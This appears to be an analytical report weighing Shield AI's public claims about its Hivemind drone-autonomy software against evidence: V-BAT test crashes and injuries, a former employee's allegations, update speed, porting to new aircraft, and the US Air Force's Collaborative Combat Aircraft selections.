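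The data from Ukraine probably also cover a short period. Tseng gave his figure nine months after September 2025, when Shield AI was just starting to test the V-BAT with a Ukrainian company's strike drone. James Lythgoe, who runs Shield AI's Ukrainian operations, said this would be the first time Hivemind was installed in another company's hardware in Ukraine (Rozouvan, 2025, *Shield AI pairing V-BAT with strike platform made by unnamed Ukrainian company*).

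The direction of the claim is believable. *Ukraine's AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*, a 2024 Reuters story in The Christian Science Monitor, reported that AI-guided drones were far more likely to hit their targets in early tests. But those drones used dozens of Ukrainian-made systems, so the gain isn't unique to Hivemind.

### Crashes in the company's own fleet

In June 2026 Reuters published a much less flattering account of the V-BAT, Jeans's *Drone crashes and severed fingers*. It draws on interviews with 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, and on company presentations and legal papers. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Jeans that crashes had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BATs in the company's internal fleet in 18 months. All the crashes happened during testing or training. One set fire to more than 40 acres of grass in Texas.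 In February the company paused flights for several weeks to look for the causes of a series of crashes.

Shield AI didn't comment on the crashes in its internal fleet. It said that "operational mishaps are common" for this kind of drone, that V-BATs had flown 18,000 hours since 2019, and that customers had experienced only 10 operational mishaps since early 2025.

The 50 crashes happened in the company's internal fleet over 18 months, while the 18,000 hours go back to 2019 and seem to include customers' aircraft, so dividing one by the other doesn't give a crash rate. Calculating the rate requires the hours that the internal fleet flew in those same 18 months, which nobody has published. The fleet would have averaged one crash every 60 hours if it flew 3,000 hours, or one every 180 if it flew 9,000. If the 18,000 hours include test and training flights, the internal fleet can't have flown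 more than that, so it must have averaged at least one crash for every 360 hours.

The 10 customer mishaps aren't comparable with the 50 crashes either. In Shield AI's *V-BAT* (2026), an interview the company posted three weeks after the Reuters story, Jeff Mabry, the new head of the V-BAT programme, defined a mishap as any event that involves injury, property damage or a repair, and said most cause minor damage. If the company counted customer mishaps that way, 10 is a low number. But customers may also fly less, and in less risky ways, than engineers testing new features.

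Mabry also cited more than 13,000 missions and a lifetime readiness rate above 98%. Readiness is the share of the time that an aircraft is fit to fly when needed, so a fleet can have a high rate and still crash often. The 13,000 missions took 18,000 hours, an average of less than an hour and a half each, so many must have been short flights for a drone that can stay up for 12 hours.

### Injuries, a near-collision and a whistleblower

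After a V-BAT injured the Navy serviceman in April 2024, Shield AI added a warning near the propeller and more hands-on training, and later changed the V-BAT so it could take off and land without anyone holding it. Ryan Tseng told Forbes that the V-BAT was now "just a radically better airplane". When Forbes reported the accident in 2025, Tseng called the story "sensationalized", and the finance chief, Kingsley Afemikhe, told CFO Dive that the company "strongly disagreed" that it had overlooked safety.

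On 12 May 2026, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian Navy official and fractured a third during a Shield AI training exercise on a boat off Texas. The company blamed a breach of safety procedures and said the product had no defect. Romania's defence ministry was still investigating and said it was too early to assign fault. Whoever was at fault, a second injury so similar to the first suggests that the warning, the training and the new landing system had not kept people's hands away from the propeller.

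A near-collision in July 2025 is more relevant to autonomy than either injury. Shield AI was testing whether V-BATs could detect and avoid other aircraft, and two employees flew near one in a Cessna. The drone didn't detect the Cessna, and the employees had to steer out of the drone's way. Jeans doesn't say whether the detection software was part of Hivemind, but noticing other aircraft is part of any pilot's job. Tests exist to find such failures, so this one is forgivable, but one of the employees had brought his young son, which is much harder to excuse.

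Jacob Miller, a former product manager, says in his lawsuit that the child was injured, and that the company refused to report the incident and then promoted the pilot (Claims Journal, 2026). He also says the company took him off the accident review board after he complained about safety.

In a separate whistleblower complaint to the US Department of Labor, Miller alleges that Shield AI told the Greek military a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. He also alleges that the company falsified or removed data in accident reports to help win contracts. Shield AI said his claims "lack merit" and that it would fight them. Two other people confirmed the near-collision to Jeans, but Jeans cites only the complaint for the Greek flight, and Greece's military didn't reply to him.

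If the Greek allegation is true, it would cast doubt on any demonstration of autonomy that the company ran itself. It would cast less doubt on the jamming tests near Kyiv, because the Ukrainians supplied the jammers and recorded the results. But Miller lists Ukraine among the customers that received altered accident data, and Ukraine declined to comment.

Nobody has published the causes of the 50 crashes. The engine, the airframe, the flight controls, the operators or Hivemind could have caused them, and probably some mixture did. The crashes are strong evidence that the V-BAT was unreliable in testing, but they don't show that Hivemind was to blame.

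Romania told Reuters that its $30 million agreement with Shield AI was still in effect. Jennings (2026), in *Polish Navy selects V-BAT VTOL UAS*, reports that the company announced a sale to Poland on 23 June, less than three weeks after the investigation appeared.

### Faster updates and more risk

Tseng told CSIS that changing flight software in some American programmes can take a year. He attributed this to the United States being very cautious about risk, and said Ukraine accepts new software within a day because it is fighting for survival. His best point was that he knew of nobody in the industry who was rehearsing how to get a software change into combat in 24 or 48 hours. He doubted that a military could suddenly learn to do this in a war.

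The wrong-way flight supports his argument. An enemy can change its jamming in a day, and a navigation system that takes a year to update would be useless for most of that year. The mistake also did fairly little harm, because the V-BAT had nobody on board and came down in a field.

The risk of a bad update can fall on people who didn't choose to take it, such as those in a Cessna that a drone fails to detect. Slower, more cautious approval exists largely to protect them. Losing a drone over a test range costs money, so a sensible rule might allow quick changes for uncrewed flights in closed airspace but require much more evidence before the aircraft flies near people. Tseng partly allows for this, since he wants assurance as well as speed, but he didn't say who would check the software in a 24-hour cycle.

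With so little time, officials would have to rely heavily on the company's own tests and accident reports. Miller's allegation about falsified data is therefore very important to Tseng's case, because faster approval is only reasonable if those records are honest. Outside audits would be the obvious way to check them. Afemikhe said the company had passed two government safety audits since the 2024 injury, but he didn't describe what the auditors examined.

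The Pentagon seems willing to accept the risk. Shield AI's next aircraft, a jet called the X-BAT, will use the same flight controls as the V-BAT, according to a company presentation that Jeans saw. When he asked whether this was a worry, a Pentagon spokesperson cited a mandate to "embrace risk, break things". Williams (2026) reports in *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months* that the US Navy was putting another $150 million into developing the jet in October 2026. An X-BAT should cost about $30 million, 30 times as much as a V-BAT, so losing X-BATs in tests at a similar rate to V-BATs would be very expensive.

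## Moving Hivemind from one aircraft to another

Tseng also claims that engineers can move Hivemind to new aircraft quickly. Shield AI and its partners have repeatedly flown Hivemind on a new type of aircraft within a few months, which is good evidence for part of his claim. But most of these aircraft were test vehicles, and very few are known to have entered service with Hivemind aboard.

### Tseng's case for standard tools

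Tseng told CSIS that autonomy is "not a well-industrialized process". He said that a group of brilliant people with doctorates starts each project from the ground up, and that the supply of such people is limited. By comparison, he said, Android and iOS give phone app developers tools and guardrails that make them a hundred times faster than they could have been 15 years earlier. He thinks autonomy still lacks anything similar.

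Tools matter to Tseng's argument because he wants performance, assurance and speed together, and it is easy to gain one by sacrificing another. A team can finish capable software quickly by skipping tests, or make it safer by taking a year over every change. Shared tools could ease this conflict if engineers test a component thoroughly once and then use it in many aircraft. That only works if the component behaves equally well in each of them, and a planner that works on a slow drone may command a turn that a jet can't make.

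Shield AI's remedy is Hivemind Enterprise, a set of development tools that other manufacturers use to build their own AI pilots. The tools supply common functions such as route planning and communication between aircraft, and the customer adds its own sensors and AI models. MilitaryLeak (2026) reports that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, a Japanese customer, had previously put significant effort into combining several open-source products into its own system for coding, AI training, simulation and hardware tests. Tseng complains about this sort of duplicated work.

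He also has a product to sell. Hivemind brought in about 30% of Shield AI's revenue in the year to March 2025, according to Mathews, and the company hopes to raise that share to 50% by 2028. Singapore and South Korea already license the software.

### How engineers port the software

Engineers start by separating mission autonomy, the software that makes tactical decisions, from the flight controls, which keep the aircraft stable. If Hivemind decides to intercept an aircraft to the north, another layer has to turn that decision into movements of the control surfaces and throttle. On the BQM-177A, a target drone that imitates anti-ship missiles, the US Navy calls this layer Advanced Vehicle Control Laws. Naval Aviation News' *Navy Demonstrates AI Autonomy on BQM-177A Target* (2025) describes it as translating high-level commands into flight-control inputs in real time.

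Autonomy software and aircraft need an agreed way to exchange messages. The US Air Force owns a standard for this, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). With a standard, each autonomy program and each type of aircraft needs to be made compatible only once, so connecting *m* programs to *n* types of aircraft takes *m* + *n* pieces of work instead of as many as *m* × *n*. For six programs and ten types of aircraft, that is 16 instead of up to 60. The Air Force's main reason for having a standard is to avoid depending on a single supplier, as Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs its fighter purchases, explained in the Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*.

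Engineers then usually build a mathematical model of the new aircraft that describes how fast it accelerates, how tightly it turns and how soon it responds to a command. Hivemind first flies this model on ordinary computers (software-in-the-loop testing). In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the software runs on the aircraft's real computer while a simulator feeds it artificial sensor readings. This can expose faults that a desktop simulation misses, such as a computer too slow to keep up. Vehicle-in-the-loop testing then uses the aircraft itself, before any autonomous flight.

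Mitsubishi's engineers moved from software to hardware testing in under two weeks, a step that had previously taken them months, according to Defence Leaders' *Shield AI and MHI Complete Autonomous Drone Tests in Under 60 Days*. They began testing with the vehicle within another two weeks, and the project ended with two flights in which test drones chased a virtual aircraft.

Engineers can also tune Hivemind before they have a simulation of the aircraft's motion. Shield AI (2025) reports that its engineers did this in the lab for the MQ-20 Avenger, a jet drone made by General Atomics, and that it put Hivemind on the aircraft in twelve weeks. This order saves time at the start but leaves more faults to find in later tests.

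### What engineers must redo each time

In his August interview, Brandon Tseng said that about 90% of what Shield AI builds carries over from one platform to the next. He didn't say whether he meant lines of code, functions or hours of work. The parts that build a map and choose a plan probably carry over best. Engineers still have to connect the software to the new aircraft's flight controls, adjust it to the aircraft's limits, and adapt it to different sensors and radios.

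Putting Hivemind on the BQM-177A required a lot of work outside Hivemind itself. Defense Daily reports that the aircraft's manufacturer, Kratos, updated the control software and fitted the equipment, while another firm, CTSi, built the screens for planning and controlling the mission. Scott reports in *USN demonstrates AI autonomy on BQM-177A subsonic target* that the aircraft also had to pass the Navy's safety and airworthiness process before it flew.

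Reusing 90% of the code would cut a project's total time by less than 90%, because writing software is only part of the work. If writing software takes a share *s* of the total time, the reuse saves 0.9*s*. If it takes half the time, and testing, equipment and approval take the rest, the saving is 45%. To go much faster, engineers also have to shorten the tests, which can reduce assurance.

### What Hivemind did in the air

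A first flight can mean very little or quite a lot, depending on what the software had to do.

| Aircraft | Date | What Hivemind did |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-20 | February 2025 | Basic tasks, which operators entered as text commands |
| MQ-20 | June 2025 | Formation flying and combat patrol with a simulated copy of the aircraft |
| BQM-177A | August 2025 | One flight to test the control layer and another with some added autonomous behaviour |
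| BQM-177A | December 2025 | Two real aircraft defended patrol areas together against simulated attackers |
| YFQ-44A | February 2026 | Accepted changes to its mission in flight and carried out "initial operational behaviors" |

The MQ-20 flights show clear progress in four months. ASDNews' *Shield AI Advances Combat-Ready Autonomy with 2nd MQ-20 Avenger Flight*, a company release, describes the February tasks as "administrative" and the June ones as tactical. But the MQ-20 was a fairly easy aircraft to start with. The War Zone's *MQ-20 Avenger Tests ‘Hivemind’ AI In Orange Flag Exercise* reports that General Atomics had tested different autonomy systems on it for several years and also flew it with government-provided software at the same February exercise.

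The BQM-177A took longer. The Navy awarded the contract in August 2024, and Hivemind first flew the drone a year later. Not all of that year went into porting, because the contract covered an entire test bed, but it is still much longer than the "days not months" advertised on Shield AI's product page.

The Navy described the August flights with more restraint than the company did. Greg Crewse, who manages the Navy's aerial targets, said the team had tested the control layer "while adding some autonomy elements", and that the benefits would come "when fully integrated". The Navy wants targets that manoeuvre more like real missiles, and a cheap way to try out missions for future uncrewed aircraft before anyone builds them. In its account, the Navy confirms that Hivemind flew the drone but gives no measure of how well.

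The fullest description of the December flight is again a company press release, which ASDNews carried. The two drones worked with a virtual F-18 to stop simulated aircraft from entering their patrol areas or attacking friendly forces. Shield AI called the test a success but didn't say how many attackers got through.

The YFQ-44A is the most important of the three because it is a prototype for the Air Force's uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Anduril, another American defence company, makes it. According to Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026), the software completed every test point the flight required. *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported in November that Hivemind had enabled several CCAs to fly in formation and use tactics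 for fighting aircraft beyond visual range. Those tasks are much closer to what the Air Force wants CCAs to do than accepting a new instruction in flight.

### More than 30 platforms

Brandon Tseng said in August 2026 that Hivemind had "flown on more than 30 platforms across air, sea, and land". *Powered by Hivemind*, Shield AI's case study of its work with the European weapons maker Destinus, gives the same number for platforms on which the company has "integrated" the software. That is a weaker claim, because engineers can install software on an aircraft that never flies. Neither Tseng nor the company listed the platforms.

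Many of the known examples are tests. The X-62A is a research aircraft, and the MQ-20 and BQM-177A served as stand-ins for future combat drones. Everstine's *Airbus, Shield AI Complete Autonomous H145 Helo Flight Test* reports that Airbus flew an H145 helicopter with Hivemind in June 2025, in an internally funded effort to win a Marine Corps programme. Shield AI says it integrated Hivemind on the Destinus Hornet in under two months. The Hornet was a test bed for a cruise missile called the Ruta, and Hivemind had not yet been installed on the Ruta itself at the time of the case study.

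The best-documented aircraft in service is Shield AI's own V-BAT, and the company also says that Hivemind is flying one-way attack drones in Ukraine. The Nova saw combat too, but Shield AI has discontinued it. Other aircraft may be in service, especially with foreign customers. A count that gives a single test flight the same weight as years of service is a poor measure of how widely militaries rely on the software. A list showing the number of aircraft of each type, their flight hours and whether a military still uses them would be far more useful.

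Brandon also said that porting Hivemind took three years for the F-16 and 120 days for a Kratos Firejet, and that two engineers can now build and fly an AI pilot for an attack drone in under two weeks. Shield AI has probably become faster, but these are very different jobs. An F-16 has people aboard, while an attack drone is cheap and designed to be destroyed. The three years also seem to include inventing the method. Shield AI bought Heron only 17 months before the first X-62A flights, so Brandon was probably counting from late 2019, when Heron was preparing for the AlphaDogfight Trials. A fairer test would be to port Hivemind to two similar aircraft, several years apart, with the same safety requirements.

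### Honeywell's six weeks

The most detailed example of another company using the tools is Honeywell Aerospace, a large maker of aircraft electronics. *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Honeywell's engineers began training on Hivemind in late April and had flown a BFD-SE8, a small multirotor drone, autonomously by mid-June. Honeywell and Shield AI estimated that this would otherwise have taken 54 weeks.

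At a demonstration in Minnesota on 8 July, the drone took off, followed a planned route, went around a no-fly zone and came back. Honeywell's team then spent three months on its own software for detecting and tracking targets. In October, one drone found a target and passed the information to another, which flew to the target and delivered a payload.

Dividing 54 weeks by six gives a ninefold saving, but the 54 weeks are an estimate, since nobody built the same system without Hivemind. If Honeywell could have built the system without Hivemind in 24 weeks, the saving would be fourfold. Mitsubishi's comparison has a better baseline because its engineers had done similar work before, but it covers only part of a project.

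About 23 weeks passed between late April and the October mission, nearly four times as long as it took to reach the first flight. Tom Schaefer, who runs Hivemind Enterprise, said his product handled "the autonomy basics" so that Honeywell could work on detection and tracking. This division of labour is sensible, but the six weeks to first flight therefore cover the part that Shield AI had largely built already.

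The result is weak evidence about fighters. A multirotor can stop and hover while its software calculates what to do, whereas a fighter has to keep moving and can break up or crash if the software commands the wrong manoeuvre. The project also does not show that manufacturers can do without specialists, because Honeywell used its own autonomy team. It does support a more modest version of Tseng's argument, that capable engineers at another company can learn the tools and fly an aircraft with them within weeks.

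Showing that Hivemind can be trusted on a new aircraft is harder than getting it to fly one. Honeywell and Shield AI plan to combine Hivemind with Honeywell's certified avionics and eventually use it in commercial aviation, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Honeywell, Shield AI partner on AI-powered flight autonomy for defense, commercial aviation*. Matt Milas, who heads Honeywell's defence and space business, said in Honeywell Aerospace's (2026) announcement that trust has to be built into the architecture, "not bolted on after". He was promoting Honeywell's own products, but he has a point. A quick first flight doesn't show how long it will take to satisfy a regulator.

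### The Air Force's choice

The Air Force's decisions are stronger evidence than any company demonstration, because it could compare Hivemind with competitors and was spending its own money. In February 2026 it chose Shield AI for CCA development work. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Shield AI Selected as Mission Autonomy Provider for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program* says the choice followed a competitive evaluation. The Air Force also chose Collins Aerospace, part of the defence group RTX. Collins's software flew on General Atomics' YFQ-42A, and Hivemind flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A. These flights showed that both companies could work with A-GRA. Swapping the two programs between the aircraft would be a stronger test of portability.

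Shield AI (2026) announced in June that it had won a CCA production contract, but did not mention that other companies had won one too. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies in the pool: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Collins and Shield AI. Anduril, Collins and Shield AI also won funding to get their software ready for service sooner. Anduril, which makes the jet that Hivemind has been flying, is therefore competing with Shield AI to supply the software for it.

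The Air Force released no scores or ranking with the announcement. It said it picked the three for their ability to meet "aggressive schedule and affordability requirements". This is good evidence that Shield AI can work fast at an acceptable price, a large part of what Tseng claims, but weaker evidence that Hivemind performs better in combat than its competitors. A-GRA also makes porting easier for all six companies, which must comply with it, so some of the speed Shield AI advertises comes from a standard its rivals can use too.

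The competition should eventually give a clearer answer. Helfrich said the Air Force would review the three companies' progress after six months, keep one or two for another six, and make a final choice in summer 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives its operators what they need, and it can buy licences from any of the six companies over six years. These terms give companies a strong reason to keep improving their software after they win.

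The public may learn who won but not by how much. Both CCA types are due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026), a spokesperson said the Air Force would "provide limited details" afterwards, and declined to discuss the test plans or the results it hoped for.

### Winning over the established manufacturers

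Shield AI also wants the big defence contractors to put Hivemind on their own aircraft. Ryan Tseng told Mathews in 2025 that the company was working with eight of the US military's 25 main contractors. Mathews pointed out that these projects were demonstrations that brought in little revenue, and that Shield AI still had to prove itself to the contractors and eventually to the Pentagon. Gary Steele, the chief executive, accepted that customers would need confidence in the software first.

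The contractors have good reasons to hesitate. General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman are in the Air Force's software pool themselves, and Shield AI's X-BAT jet could compete with their aircraft. Michael Atwood of General Atomics welcomed the June 2025 MQ-20 flight because it showed that his company could test autonomy "from multiple vendors", but his comment did not commit the company to Hivemind.

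The Air Force's policy of buying software separately from aircraft avoids some of this reluctance. If the Air Force picks Hivemind for the CCA, Shield AI won't have to persuade Anduril to buy it. Elsewhere, the manufacturer's decision still matters. Airbus hopes to deliver an autonomous Lakota helicopter to the Marine Corps within a "couple of years", and Carl Forsling, who works on strategy there, told Mathews that the market would grow if that succeeded.
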